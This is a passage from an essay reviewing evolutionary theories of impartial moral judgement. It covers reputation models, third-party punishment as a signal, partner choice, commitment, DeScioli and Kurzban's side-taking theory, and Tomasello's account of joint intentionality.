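These results assume that everyone has the same opinion of each person. Suppose Bruno thinks Carla is a shirker, while Dario thinks well of her. Bruno refuses to mind her stall, and Dario sees this and concludes that Bruno is selfish. When Dario later refuses to help Bruno, Bruno's friends think worse of Dario. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes how one disagreement can lead to more in this way, because people's opinions affect how they interpret later behaviour. The leading eight rules become less effective when people form their own opinions from unreliable information.

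One remedy is for Dario to ask what Bruno believed about Carla. Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin (2019) modelled this in *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation*. Observers in their model judge a donor using either their own opinion of the recipient ("egocentric") or the donor's opinion ("empathetic"). An empathetic Dario would approve of Bruno for refusing someone Bruno considered a shirker. The parameter *E* is the probability that an observer takes the donor's perspective. Empathy in this narrow sense doesn't require the observer to feel anything for either party.

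Each person in the model always helps, never helps, or discriminates by helping only those they consider good. People sometimes fail to give help they intended to give and sometimes misjudge what they see. In the main example, each error occurs 2% of the time. Strategies with higher payoffs spread.

The effect of perspective-taking is easiest to see in a population where everyone discriminates under Stern Judging. The equations of Radzvilavicius and colleagues imply that without perspective-taking (*E* = 0), each discriminator has a good reputation with exactly half of the others on average, and so does a rare defector. The defector therefore gets as much help as anyone while giving none. With full perspective-taking (*E* = 1), discriminators have a good reputation with about 96% of the others and a defector with about 6%, so helping is advantageous.

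In simulations of 100 individuals, average cooperation ranged from almost none to almost universal as *E* increased. Stern Judging produced the most cooperation when *E* was high but did badly when it was low. Scoring did best at low *E* despite its faults, because observers who ignore the recipient's reputation cannot disagree about it. Earlier models with a single public reputation for each person are mathematically equivalent to setting *E* at 1, which is why Stern Judging did so well in them.

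Perspective-taking can spread in this model as people copy those who do well. Under Stern Judging, it becomes common if it starts above a certain threshold, which falls as the benefit of help grows relative to what the helper gives up. Below the threshold, it declines to zero and defectors take over. Under Simple Standing, it eventually disappears. The model therefore explains how a habit of judging people by what they believed could last, but not how it first became common enough to be advantageous.

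An observer who takes Bruno's perspective is fair to Bruno, and Adam Smith's observer also begins by imagining the actor's situation. But taking his perspective does not help Carla, who may be an excellent neighbour with a malicious rival. In the model, observers also know Bruno's real opinion of her, whereas in a real market he could refuse out of laziness and later claim he had heard bad things about her.

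Gossip is another remedy, since it brings opinions closer together. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) analyses a model by Kawakatsu and colleagues in which people form opinions privately and then gossip before they next observe anyone. The model ranges from purely private opinions when there is no gossip to full agreement when gossip is unlimited. Above a critical amount of gossip, people agree enough for cooperation to hold.

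However, gossip may divide a population into groups that agree internally but disagree with each other. In *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022), increasing the number of separate gossip groups quickly lowers the average reputation. This can allow defectors to spread under Stern Judging and Shunning, whereas Simple Standing supports cooperation with any number of groups. Stern Judging supports cooperation with more groups if people interact mostly within their own. Replacing the labels "good" and "bad" with graded scores can also reduce disagreement. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023), people help anyone whose score exceeds a threshold, so one bad report need not ruin a person's reputation.

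In all these models, cooperation depends more on agreement about reputations than on their accuracy. If every stallholder believes a false rumour about Carla, they can all refuse her without damaging their own reputations, and cooperation continues among the rest. Shared opinion can therefore support Mead's generalised other without making it more like Smith's impartial spectator.

### Punishment as a signal

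Indirect reciprocity explains why someone might refuse to help a cheat, but the man in the queue may do something riskier. In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) argue that people who punish selfishness show observers that they are not selfish themselves.

A signal of this kind is informative only if it is harder for untrustworthy people to send. In the model, a Signaller decides whether to punish, and a Chooser then decides whether to take the Signaller as a partner. Trustworthy Signallers do best by cooperating when someone trusts them, and the others do best by exploiting their partner. The Chooser can't see which type a Signaller is. Punishing is sometimes easy enough to be worth doing for the sake of being chosen, and this is more often the case for trustworthy Signallers.

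Jordan and colleagues give two reasons for this difference. First, punishment protects future victims, and they may reward the punisher, or leaders who want people to cooperate may do so. Someone who already gets such rewards for being trustworthy is also well placed to get them for punishing. Second, trustworthy people attract more partners, who can protect them against retaliation or join in the punishment. Both reasons are plausible, but a feared bully might also find it easy to punish, and he would make a poor partner.

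In one setting from their simulations, 40% of trustworthy Signallers and 10% of exploitative ones can punish at little loss to themselves. After allowing for how common each type is, a Chooser who accepts everybody expects to lose 2 from exploitative partners for every 1 she gains from trustworthy ones, so she would do better to stay alone. If she accepts only punishers, she gains 0.4 and loses 0.2, which is better than staying alone. Signallers then have a reason to punish whenever they can do so at little loss.

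Now suppose that Signallers can also help a third party, and that helping is easy for 90% of trustworthy people and 10% of exploitative ones. The Chooser meets someone who punishes but does not help. Her expected gain from accepting this person is only 0.04, and her expected loss is 0.18, so she should reject someone she would have accepted when punishment was the only signal. The theory therefore predicts that people will punish less, and gain less trust by punishing, when they can also help.

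Jordan and colleagues tested this online with pairs of participants, a Signaller and a Chooser. The Signaller first played a game with other people as a Helper, who could share money, or as a Punisher, who could pay to punish somebody for refusing to share money with a third person. In some conditions the Signaller played both roles, each in a separate group. The Chooser then decided how much money to entrust to the Signaller, depending on what the Signaller had done. The experimenters tripled that sum, and the Signaller decided how much to return.

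| | Punishment only | Punishment and helping | Helping only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 397 | 393 | 409 |
| Signallers who punished | 41% | 30% | – |
| Extra trust for punishers (percentage points) | 16 | 4 | – |
| Extra money returned by punishers (percentage points) | 8 | −0.3 | – |
| Signallers who helped | – | 82% | 81% |
| Extra trust for helpers (percentage points) | – | 37 | 39 |
| Extra money returned by helpers (percentage points) | – | 22 | 25 |

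When punishment was the only signal, Choosers trusted punishers more, and punishers were in fact more trustworthy. When Signallers could also help, fewer of them punished, and punishing earned them little extra trust. In that case, punishers were no more trustworthy than non-punishers after controlling for helping. The opportunity to punish, by contrast, had little effect on the value of helping as a signal.

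The threat of retaliation probably does not explain why Choosers favoured punishers, because Signallers could not retaliate in the trust game. In a further experiment, Jordan and colleagues compared this game with the ultimatum game, in which a person can reject a low offer and leave both players with nothing. Although a willingness to retaliate is useful in the ultimatum game, punishers received only 3 percentage points more than non-punishers there, compared with 16 in the trust game.

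The experiment is good evidence that people treat punishment as a sign of character. It is weaker evidence about evolution, because the experimenters did not vary how costly it was to punish or to be trustworthy. They relied on the habits participants brought with them, as the paper acknowledges. Participants may have learned in ordinary life that bystanders who object tend to be decent.

Later experiments also favour helping as the stronger signal. In *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, participants invested more in both punishment and helping when someone was watching, but the increase was larger for helping, and participants preferred helpers as partners by a wider margin. In *Why we don't always punish*, 82% of participants preferred a third party who compensated the victim. Third parties who did nothing risked being liked less. Only 45% of participants preferred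 a third party who accepted an unfair offer on someone else's behalf, compared with 73% for a victim who accepted one, so people apparently admire inaction more in a victim than in a bystander.

A punisher's reputation also depends on who he is and what he seems to want. *Both Loved and Feared* reports that people see third-party punishers as both formidable and likeable, though these benefits may be open only to dominant individuals. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, cooperation fell when punishers made money by punishing, but not when the rules let them punish only unfair offers. This suggests that cooperation fell because people stopped trusting punishers to choose the right targets. If a punisher does benefit through his reputation, he probably benefits most when he does not seem to be punishing for personal gain.

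### Fairness between people who can leave

Reputation matters most when people can choose whom to deal with. Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber used this idea in 2013 to explain fairness, which they defined as sharing the burdens and benefits of cooperation in a way that respects everyone's interests. Suppose two equally skilled people catch fish together and the catch is worth 10. If either could easily find another partner who shares equally, anyone who offers only 3 will soon lose their partner. Someone who accepts 3 also does badly compared with those who insist on 5. Selection should therefore favour people who offer and expect about half. Someone who does twice the work of their partner can find others who will give them a correspondingly larger share, so the fair split depends on what each person contributes.

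The explanation does not need groups to compete or anyone to impose fines. Partners only have to leave. It also explains why people might take an interest in disputes that do not concern them, since the way a man divides a catch with somebody else is good evidence of how he would divide one with them. (Michael Tomasello's account of early human morality also relies on partner choice.)

People with better alternatives can demand more. If one fisherman owns the only boat, he can offer less than an equal share of the catch and still find partners. Partner choice then supports an unequal bargain, which an impartial observer might well consider unfair. To explain real impartiality, the theory has to assume that our ancestors usually had similar alternatives, or that a sense of fairness formed under those conditions now operates under different ones. A tourist has almost no bargaining power, because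 she will never be anyone's fishing partner. A stallholder who cheats her loses business only if local people take his behaviour as a warning about how he might treat them.

### Why norms seem to come from outside

People don't usually experience the rule against cheating as a personal preference or a condition of business. The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls this externalisation. In *A commitment account of norm externalisation*, Khan argues that people experience an externalised norm as both *objective*, meaning imposed on them from outside, and *absolute*, meaning that it applies to everybody, whatever their group. In one study that Khan cites, children aged four to six often conceded that grapes were yummy only "for some people", but did not make such concessions about good and bad actions.

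Stanford's explanation begins with the danger that generous people will be exploited. If Ana merely has a strong desire to share, she may go on sharing with people who don't. If she thinks that everyone must share, she will also avoid people who refuse. Externalisation therefore leads her to choose partners by the same norms that motivate her, even when those norms change. If she comes to believe that people should share tools as well as food, she will start lending her tools and looking for partners who lend theirs, without having to learn the two habits separately.

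It is not clear why this requires a feeling of objectivity. An intense dislike of anyone's failure to share, including one's own, would seem to work just as well. Khan accepts that other mechanisms could have worked but replies that Stanford wants to explain the one humans have. This is a fair description of Stanford's aim, but it leaves his explanation incomplete, since showing that a feeling was useful does not show why evolution produced it instead of an equally useful alternative. Khan also notes that researchers disagree about whether people everywhere distinguish moral norms from social conventions.

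Khan also objects that Stanford never explains how people find out which norms others have externalised. Khan's answer relies on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of commitment. A person commits to an action by sending a signal that gives her more incentive to do it and leads others to expect it.

Khan illustrates this with a stag hunt. Two hunters get 3 each if both hunt stag, and 1 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, he gets nothing and the other gets 2. Stag is better if the partner can be relied on, but hare is safer. Suppose one hunter first commits to stag, and breaking that commitment would damage his reputation and reduce his payoff by 2. Hunting hare now gives him 0 if his partner hunts stag and −1 if his partner hunts hare, whereas hunting stag gives him 3 or 0. He should therefore hunt stag whatever his partner does, and since his partner knows this, his partner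 should hunt stag too.

According to Khan, moral gossip can create a similar commitment. If Sandy tells Betty that it was terrible of Danny to leave his infant home alone, Betty will expect Sandy not to do the same. If Sandy later does, Betty will think her a hypocrite as well as a bad parent and may avoid her. Condemning Danny therefore gives Sandy more to lose if she does the same. Khan cites experiments by Jordan and others in 2017 in which people judged such hypocrites more harshly than those who did wrong without having condemned anyone. Participants were more lenient towards people who condemned an act but admitted that they sometimes did it too, so people seem to object to the false signal rather than to weakness of will. Condemning others' behaviour also impressed participants more than claiming to behave well.

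This explains why people might prefer norms that apply to everybody. If Sandy criticises Danny for missing a ritual dance, Betty learns about Sandy's plans only if she knows that Sandy belongs to Danny's tribe and has the same duties. If Sandy says it was wrong of Danny to steal all the bananas, Betty can learn about Sandy's plans without knowing much about her. Such general norms would have become more useful as societies grew and people had to deal with strangers.

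Khan's account explains an agent-neutral standard better than the theories of group competition and coalitions do, because Sandy's words are useful to Betty only if they bind Sandy as well as Danny. But such a standard may protect only insiders, and someone could feel that "Nobody may steal from us" is as objective as any other norm.

### Committing oneself to punish

Commitment can also explain punishment more directly. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) develops the economist Robert Frank's idea that moral emotions commit people to acts they would otherwise have reason to avoid. Suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game has €10 to divide. A responder who would accept anything might receive €1. If proposers know that she would angrily reject anything below €4, they have a reason to offer her €4. She therefore gains from being disposed to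 reject low offers, even though she loses money each time she rejects one.

Someone can lose by acting unselfishly or vengefully but gain from being known to be committed to doing so. Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that this mechanism can work without repeated dealings or related partners. It may work through partner choice, but it can also change how existing partners behave. They also think it explains why humans differ so much from other primates. Hunter-gatherers are about as closely related to members of their group as chimpanzees or gorillas are to theirs, and human interactions aren't repeated more often. But humans make a living by planning ahead and working together, so they more often have to trust somebody who will act later.

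A commitment to punish need not benefit the group. In the ultimatum game, it only secures a larger share of a fixed sum, and Akdeniz and van Veelen note that even commitments that harm the common good can evolve. This fits with people having a desire for revenge as well as a sense of fairness. It also suggests a limit on how far the theory extends to third parties. A man gains most from a reputation for avenging wrongs against his family and business partners, since they will reward him for it. He gains less from a commitment to defend any passing tourist, unless others take it as evidence that he is honest in general.

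### Does a good name require real impartiality?

Frank argued that moral emotions are hard to fake, so the easiest way to look trustworthy may be to be trustworthy. Khan also cites Sperber and Baumard for the view that pretending is often not worth the effort and the risk of exposure. There is some evidence that observers consider how people decide to act, as well as what they do. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness*, found that people were more likely to cooperate without weighing the costs when others could see how they made the decision. Those who did so seemed more trustworthy to others, and were in fact more trustworthy. But *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* reports that punishers gain no such advantage from ignoring the costs, so observers seem less confident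 about what motivates them.

These experiments measured whether people shared money, returned it or punished others. None of them tested whether a punisher would have treated his brother the same way. Most of the reputation models can't address this question either, because everyone in them applies the same rule and the models don't include family ties.

Suppose the man in the queue gains 5 by excusing his brother, because he avoids a family quarrel, but would lose 40 in dealings with others if he became known for double standards. He does better to excuse his brother as long as the chance of exposure is below one in eight. If he is bad at estimating that chance, he might be safer judging even-handedly out of habit. But people could detect a double standard only if they saw him judge both his brother and a stranger for similar acts, and even then he could say that the cases were not alike.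 Some participants in Batson's experiments also found a way to look fair, by flipping a coin and then taking the better task regardless of the result.

Khan concedes a similar point about commitment. Sandy does not have to believe that the norm she states is objective or binding on everyone. Her reputation is at stake as long as Betty thinks she believes it. This gives Sandy a reason to behave well when Betty might find out, but not when she can be sure that Betty won't.

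Reputation therefore seems to favour a more limited kind of impartiality than Smith's. A person improves his reputation by stating rules in general terms and applying them evenly where others can compare his verdicts. Sincerity may help him too, if others are good at detecting pretence. But the benefit depends on whose opinion he needs. A potential business partner might admire him for condemning his own brother, while a cousin might conclude that he cannot be relied on in a crisis. When two local people quarrel and each has friends in the crowd, he may be unable to improve his reputation with one side without damaging it with the other.

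## Impartial rules as a way for bystanders to choose the same side

When two neighbours quarrel, each will ask mutual acquaintances for support, and backing one offends the other. DeScioli and Kurzban think this predicament explains impartiality. Their theory is that bystanders judge by rules about acts because such rules put them all on the same side, which works only if they ignore who the parties are. DeScioli and Kurzban start from the case of the condemned brother, which was a difficulty for the theories of group competition and reputation.

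Research on the evolution of moral judgement rarely starts with how bystanders choose sides. Most of it still concentrates on help for non-relatives, as Workman, Reader and Barkow note in *The Evolution and Function of Third-Party Moral Judgment* (2020). DeScioli and Kurzban criticised that approach in 2009 and proposed an alternative in 2013.

### Condemning acts that do no harm

If moral judgement evolved to make people help their relatives, partners or group, it should depend on who gets hurt and how badly. When food runs short, many animals that care for their young neglect or even kill some of their offspring, which leaves more for the others. Competition between groups should similarly favour a willingness to sacrifice one member to save five. Such judgement is consequentialist, meaning it depends only on how an act is likely to affect people's welfare.

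Human judgement is only partly like that. In one well-known puzzle, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In experiments that DeScioli and Kurzban review, 90% of participants thought it permissible to flip a switch that diverts the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. But 90% thought it impermissible to stop the trolley by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path, though the death toll is the same. In another version, the side track loops back towards the five, so diverting the trolley saves them only if something heavy on the loop stops it. Half of the participants objected when the heavy object was a man, but only a quarter objected when it was a weight with a man standing in front of it, though he would die either way.

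People also condemn acts they cannot show to be harmful. In other studies, participants objected to a family eating its dog after the dog had died naturally, and to incest that could cause no harm, and they often struggled to say why. When researchers described a market in human organs and added provisions to address participants' worries about welfare, roughly half still condemned it.

One explanation for why people condemn killing even when it would save more lives is that they follow rules of thumb. "Never kill" usually saves lives, though experimenters can always invent a case in which it doesn't. DeScioli and Kurzban reply that a rule of thumb is useful when the full calculation is difficult, but participants in these studies could easily see how many people would die. When researchers asked them about welfare separately, they answered accurately. People also abandon other rules of thumb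 when they backfire. A driver who normally waits at stop signs will drive through one if a truck is skidding towards him from behind. DeScioli and Kurzban suggest that moral judgement looks badly designed only if one assumes it is for increasing welfare, much as a penguin's wing does if one assumes it is for flying.

This is a good argument against the view that moral judgement simply measures help and harm, but it is less convincing against theories of group competition. A group might do better with a flat rule against theft than with a rule against harmful theft, since under the second rule every thief could claim that he needed the goods more than their owner did. People also do give outcomes some weight. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morality*, the weight they give to intentions and outcomes varies between contexts and individuals, and some scholars think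 it varies a good deal between cultures.

### Conscience as a defence

DeScioli and Kurzban derive conscience partly from condemnation, rather than condemnation from conscience. In a society that condemns lying regardless of its effects, a person is better off not lying, even when a lie would help everyone. Conscience may therefore have evolved partly to predict what other people will condemn. They quote the journalist H. L. Mencken, who called conscience "the inner voice that warns us somebody may be looking". Wrangham's execution hypothesis also treats conscience as protection against the group, but specifically against coalitions that kill.

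If conscience is a defence, it should weaken when condemnation is unlikely or a good excuse is available. This would explain why so many of Batson's participants praised the coin flip and then took the better task. In a study of children, most said that lying was wrong and that they would tell the truth, but most of the same children then lied to hide their cheating. A wrongdoer even benefits from still believing that the act was wrong, because he then knows what to conceal and when to apologise.

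The theory may also explain why people judge harmful acts more severely than harmful omissions. An accuser can usually prove an act more easily than a culpable failure to act, and a failed accusation may provoke retaliation. *The side-taking hypothesis for moral judgment* (DeScioli, 2016) cites an experiment in which participants were more likely to choose a harmful omission when they faced a threat of punishment. They seem to have used the distinction strategically, which would be surprising if the distinction were merely a mistake in reasoning.

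However, this explains only why people avoid acts that others condemn. As the 2009 paper acknowledges, it reduces two puzzles to one, because it doesn't explain why condemners care more about acts than about consequences.

### Three ways to choose a side

DeScioli and Kurzban (2013), in *A solution to the mysteries of morality*, looked for an explanation of impartial moral judgement in how bystanders affect one another. If a much stronger man demands your food on a desert island, there is little point in telling him that robbery is wrong. DeScioli points out that the same protest might save you if fifty other people lived there, because it could bring dozens of them to your defence. This explains why a victim would make the accusation, but not why the other fifty would listen.

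Suppose ten stallholders share a market, and Tomas has taken over part of Rosa's pitch. The other eight each take a side. Suppose also that everyone on one side clashes with everyone on the other, so the total harm is the product of the two sides' sizes. Real fights don't follow this formula exactly, but an even fight is usually worse than a lopsided one.

If the bystanders back their friends, and Rosa and Tomas have four friends each, the sides are 5 and 5 and the harm is 25. If they all back whoever is stronger, the sides are 9 and 1 and the harm is only 9. But if Tomas is stronger, he learns that he can take whatever he likes, and any of the eight bystanders may be his next victim. If they all oppose whoever broke the rule against taking another person's pitch, the harm is again 9 and Rosa wins this time, but she will lose next week if she takes someone else's pitch.

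| How bystanders choose | Sides | Cost of the fight | Who wins later disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back their friends | 5 against 5 | 25 | Depends on who has more friends there |
| Back the stronger | 9 against 1 | 9 | The stronger, every time |
| Judge the act | 9 against 1 | 9 | Whoever kept to the rule |

The dispute would do the least harm if all eight stayed out of it, because only Rosa and Tomas would clash. But the stronger of the two would win again, and the loser would have good reason to ask friends for help. DeScioli notes that bystanders often have ties to both parties, so when both ask for help, a bystander will damage at least one relationship whatever he does. In small societies without police, trivial squabbles have grown into brawls among hundreds of people because outsiders came to support their families and friends.

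Each bystander also has his own reason to follow the others. In the 9-against-1 fight, everyone on the larger side has one opponent. If a friend of Tomas leaves that side to join him, the sides become 8 and 2, and the friend has eight opponents instead of one. He would do this only if standing by Tomas were worth more to him than avoiding seven extra clashes. When everyone backs their friends, each person has five opponents. Someone who deserts his friend for the other side still has four, so he loses the friend and avoids only one clash.

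If loyalty is worth more than one clash but less than seven, people will therefore do what others around them do, whether that is judging acts or backing friends. Game theorists call each of these habits an equilibrium, because nobody gains by being the only one to depart from it. DeScioli accepts that backing friends, backing the powerful and judging acts are all possible equilibria, and expects people to use different ones in different areas of life.

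### What the theory predicts

Bystanders who want to end up on the same side need to agree on a rule, but which rule they choose matters much less. *More on evolutionary psychology and morality* (2014) reports a talk in which Kurzban gave the example of ten housemates. Adam, who is hungry, eats Bob's lunch. The other eight will side with Bob if the house has a rule against stealing, but they might side with Adam if it has a rule against refusing food to the hungry. DeScioli argues that either rule would work, as long as everybody applies the same one. The theory therefore predicts that moral rules will vary between societies and change over time, and that some will be useless or destructive. Moral rules do vary in this way, as food taboos and bans on lending at interest show, but cultural group selection also allows for this.

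The theory also implies that moral judgement can disregard consequences, since its purpose is to bring bystanders together and not to save the most lives. Kurzban, DeScioli and Fein tested this against the idea that the rule against killing is a rule of thumb for altruism. If it were, people should be most reluctant to break it when the potential victim is someone they love. Participants were in fact more willing to kill one brother to save five brothers than to kill one stranger to save five strangers. *More on evolutionary psychology and morality* reports a similar result for friends, and adds that nearly half of the participants said they would not kill a stranger to save five siblings. (Its author doubts that they would be so principled in real life.)

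These answers suggest that concern for others can conflict with moral rules, and that people more often put concern first when family is involved. They do not show that the rules evolved for choosing sides. Participants might also have assumed that their brother would agree to the sacrifice, or that they had more right to make that decision within their own family.

The theory also predicts that people will announce their judgements and attend to what others can see, because even a few dissenters can create a lot of conflict. If two of the eight stallholders think that Rosa lied about the boundary, the sides are 7 and 3. That makes 21 pairs of opponents, not much better than when everyone backed their friends. An experiment by DeScioli, Kurzban and a colleague partly supports this prediction. Participants could pay to punish someone who had failed to return a favour to another player. They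 spent $3.17 on average if they knew they would have to announce their decision to other third parties, and $1.06 if the decision was anonymous. In a survey afterwards, nobody in the public condition mentioned the audience as a reason. However, people who punish to seem trustworthy should also punish more in public. To separate the two theories, experimenters would have to vary whether the audience had already taken a side, as well as whether there was an audience.

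The theory explains why bystanders could ignore consequences, but not why they would care so much about intentions. Participants judge a man less severely if he plans to stab his enemy but then does so only because someone bumps into him. A crowd can see the wound more easily than the plan, so a rule about outcomes might often be a better public signal than a rule about intentions.

If rules decide who wins, we should expect people to fight over the rules too. DeScioli calls moral debates "fights over how fights will be settled", and cites experiments in which people argued for the rules that benefited them most. But someone who insists on the rule he prefers may find himself alone. Kubinski (2016), in *Coalitional Bargaining over Fairness*, describes this dilemma as balancing one's own interests against keeping in step with others, and notes that a person has more bargaining power if he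 can recruit a coalition with the same moral aims.

Much of this evidence counts against rival explanations without directly supporting this one. A study can show that people are not making a mistake about welfare without showing what they are doing instead. These experiments hardly test the theory's more distinctive claim, that bystanders use moral rules to predict and match each other's choices.

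### Why people everywhere dislike theft

The most obvious objection is that moral rules are much less arbitrary than the theory seems to allow. People drive on the left in some countries and on the right in others, but no society seems to back thieves against their victims as a general rule. Oliver Scott Curry's *Morality as Cooperation* presents a rival theory that predicts the content of moral rules. He argues that morality consists of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, so people everywhere should approve of helping relatives, being loyal to the group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting property. Bystanders could coordinate just as well by condemning such behaviour, so if these values are universal, something other than coordination must explain why.

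DeScioli's point about self-interest suggests a reply. A bystander may not mind which rule prevails today, but sooner or later he will be a disputant. Most stallholders have a pitch to protect and few expect to live by taking other people's, so a rule against taking pitches will usually prevail. Where people's interests divide more evenly, as between lenders and borrowers, we would expect more disagreement and more change. The 2009 paper also predicts that societies will agree when several influences on judgement point the same way. It gives the example of "boiling babies for fun", which disgust and concern for welfare both oppose.

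The reply is plausible, but it limits what the coordination theory explains. Coordination might explain why moral judgement uses general rules that apply regardless of who is involved, while people's shared interests explain most of the content of those rules. Curry's theory could then be right about which acts people condemn, even if DeScioli and Kurzban were right about why bystanders condemn them together.

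### Loyalty, coins and ordeals

People also often back their friends, and often punish them more leniently. DeScioli and Kimbrough (2018), in *Alliance Formation in a Side-Taking Experiment*, studied groups of eight who played for real money. Two players at a time fought over something they could not divide, and whoever had more supporters won it. Each player ranked the others by loyalty and automatically supported the higher-ranked disputant. Players quickly formed alliances, and formed more of them when they knew more about one another's loyalties. But neither disputant had done anything wrong, and players could choose sides only by who the disputants were, so the experiment does not show whether a rule about acts would have replaced these alliances.

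DeScioli replies that moral judgement exists alongside alliances and was never supposed to abolish them. People in some societies seem to switch between the two. The Ifugao of the Philippines had to support their relatives in every dispute except those about sorcery, which was serious enough for families to turn against their own members. Azande chiefs in Central Africa avoided close blood-brotherhood because it would have made them partial judges.

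The theory could then explain any behaviour. If someone condemns his brother, he is coordinating with the crowd, and if he defends him, he is supporting an ally. To avoid this, the theory needs to predict when people will do each. The market example suggests one prediction. Tomas's friend took on seven extra opponents by standing by him with ten people present, and would take on 27 with thirty. The theory would therefore predict that people abandon a guilty friend more readily in front of a large crowd that has already made up its mind than when few others are involved.

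Some critics also ask why bystanders need moral judgement to coordinate when they could flip a coin, which would produce sides of 9 and 1 without always favouring the same person. In the past, many people settled accusations by a duel or by testing whether the accused survived fire or boiling oil. In 2009, DeScioli and Kurzban found it puzzling that arbitrary contests could determine who was right. Their later theory explains this, because everyone can see who survives and take the same side. Among the Ashanti of Ghana, people attributed a chief's verdicts to his dead ancestors, which protected him from the anger of the losing faction.

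A rule about acts has an advantage over a coin because it can prevent fights. If a coin decided every dispute, Tomas would have an even chance of keeping any pitch he took, so he might as well try. Under a rule, he knows in advance that he would face nine opponents, and he can avoid the fight by leaving Rosa alone. This is probably the best answer to the objection, but it brings the theory closer to those it was meant to replace. If rules about acts spread because they prevented fights, their effects on welfare helped them spread, even if nobody thinks about those effects when judging.

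The theory fits quarrels in which both people have friends in the crowd, but the short-changed tourist has none. If everyone in the queue knows the stallholder and nobody knows her, they can all back their friend, which puts them on the same side as effectively as any rule could. The man who speaks up for her would then be opposing everyone else, unless the others were already in the habit of judging acts.

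How bystanders began to judge this way is unclear. DeScioli says that moral judgement brings bystanders together if most of them use it and share the same rules. Someone who judged the act while everyone else backed their friends would have lost a friend and avoided only one clash. The first people to judge this way would have gained much only if many of them already had the same rule in mind and expected the others to follow it.

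## Seeing oneself as one of us: from joint work to a group's point of view

DeScioli and Kurzban leave open how people first came to share rules for judging one another. In *Precís of a natural history of human morality*, the psychologist Michael Tomasello (2018) proposes that people learned to hold themselves and others to the same standard by working in pairs, long before they had customs, and later came to see their whole group as one large joint undertaking.

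Tomasello's theory has two steps. About 400,000 years ago, early humans began to get most of their food by working with partners. By about 150,000 years ago, modern humans were living in cultural groups too large for everyone to know everyone else. He bases the theory mostly on experiments that compare young children with chimpanzees, and he describes it as a speculative history like those of Hobbes and Rousseau. He is confident that both changes happened, but little in the argument depends on the dates.

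### Partners who could not eat alone

Tomasello takes chimpanzees and bonobos as a rough guide to the ancestors that humans shared with them. When a party of male chimpanzees hunts a monkey, each tries to block one way of escape, and afterwards everyone nearby grabs at the carcass. He interprets each hunter as only improving its own chance of getting meat. Our ancestors split from the other apes about six million years ago and probably foraged just as individually for most of the time since. Then the climate became cooler and drier, and baboons and other ground-living monkeys competed with humans for food. Humans scavenged for a while before turning to active collaboration, probably in the species *Homo heidelbergensis*. Eventually they had no good alternative to collaborating, and anyone without a partner went hungry.

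A hunter in this position has a reason to look after his partner even if the partner never returns the favour, because he will need someone to hunt with next week. He also has to be someone others want to hunt with. This is partner choice, the mechanism that Baumard, André and Sperber used to explain fairness. Tomasello (2020), in *The moral psychology of obligation*, adds that early humans first protested when a partner behaved badly, giving him a chance to change, rather than simply abandoning him. Large prey may also have made sharing easier. One chimpanzee can eat a whole monkey, but an early human could not have finished a large carcass before it spoiled, so he lost little by sharing it.

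Tomasello calls the thinking behind such teamwork joint intentionality. Two people have a joint goal, both know they have it, and each keeps a separate role and point of view. Tomasello (2018), in *Response to commentators*, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher John Searle. When it starts to rain in a park, everyone runs to the one shelter, but each person only wants to stay dry. If the same people had agreed to meet there at noon, they might make the same movements, but they would be acting together.

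Suppose two people regularly hunt antelope together, and one chases while the other waits with a spear. Over time, both learn what each job requires. For example, the chaser must drive the animal towards the spear, and the spearer must keep still until it comes close. Tomasello calls these requirements role ideals. They apply to whoever does the job, so if the two change places tomorrow, the new chaser has to meet the standard by which he judged his partner today. The standard is therefore agent-neutral, though it covers only two people and one kind of work.

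The partners also come to see that the hunt needs both of them and that either could do either job. Tomasello calls this self-other equivalence. He thinks it led them to regard each other as equally deserving of the meat, and anyone who turned up only for the meal as deserving none.

That last inference is the weakest part of the first step. Two hunters could understand that they were interchangeable, and the stronger could still take most of the antelope. Pettit (2018), in *Naturalizing Tomasello’s history of morality*, notes that Tomasello himself says self-other equivalence is not in itself a moral idea. Tomasello relies on the market for partners to get from equivalence to fair sharing. In his account, people knew little about one another's past, potential partners were fairly plentiful, and everybody had roughly equal bargaining power. The partner-choice theory of fairness needed much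 the same assumption, and both accounts fail if one hunter owns the only good spear.

### Judge and judged

Before setting out, the partners could make a joint commitment. One proposes the hunt, the other agrees, and both accept, at least implicitly, that whoever lets the other down will deserve blame. If the chaser then gives up halfway and the spearer protests, the chaser can't dismiss the protest as bad temper, because he would have protested too if their roles had been reversed. To stay in good standing, he has to join in condemning what he did. Tomasello thinks guilt is the internalised form of this self-condemnation.

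The people who assessed partners also hoped to be chosen, so everyone both judged and was judged. Tomasello uses this to distinguish his theory, in which a person cares what *we* think of him and is himself one of the "we", from theories based on reputation, in which he worries about what *they* think. If the chaser takes a nap behind a hill and the antelope escapes, the spearer may put it down to bad luck. A chaser who cared only about his reputation would then have nothing to regret, but Tomasello's chaser would judge himself as he would judge a partner who did the same.

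This is a difference in motive, and it is smaller from an evolutionary point of view. According to Tomasello, the motive spread because people whom others judged to be bad partners did not eat. He more or less accepts this distinction between motive and evolutionary cause. In his reply to commentators, he allows that selection between relatives or groups may have made people more cooperative, but says he wants to explain the psychology of commitment, obligation and guilt.

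People can also evade this inner judge, as Batson's coin-flippers did, though they would surely have objected if someone had done the same to them. Tomasello could reply that the coin-flippers had made no commitment to the other person, but most victims of wrongdoing are not the wrongdoer's partners either.

### From a pair to a people

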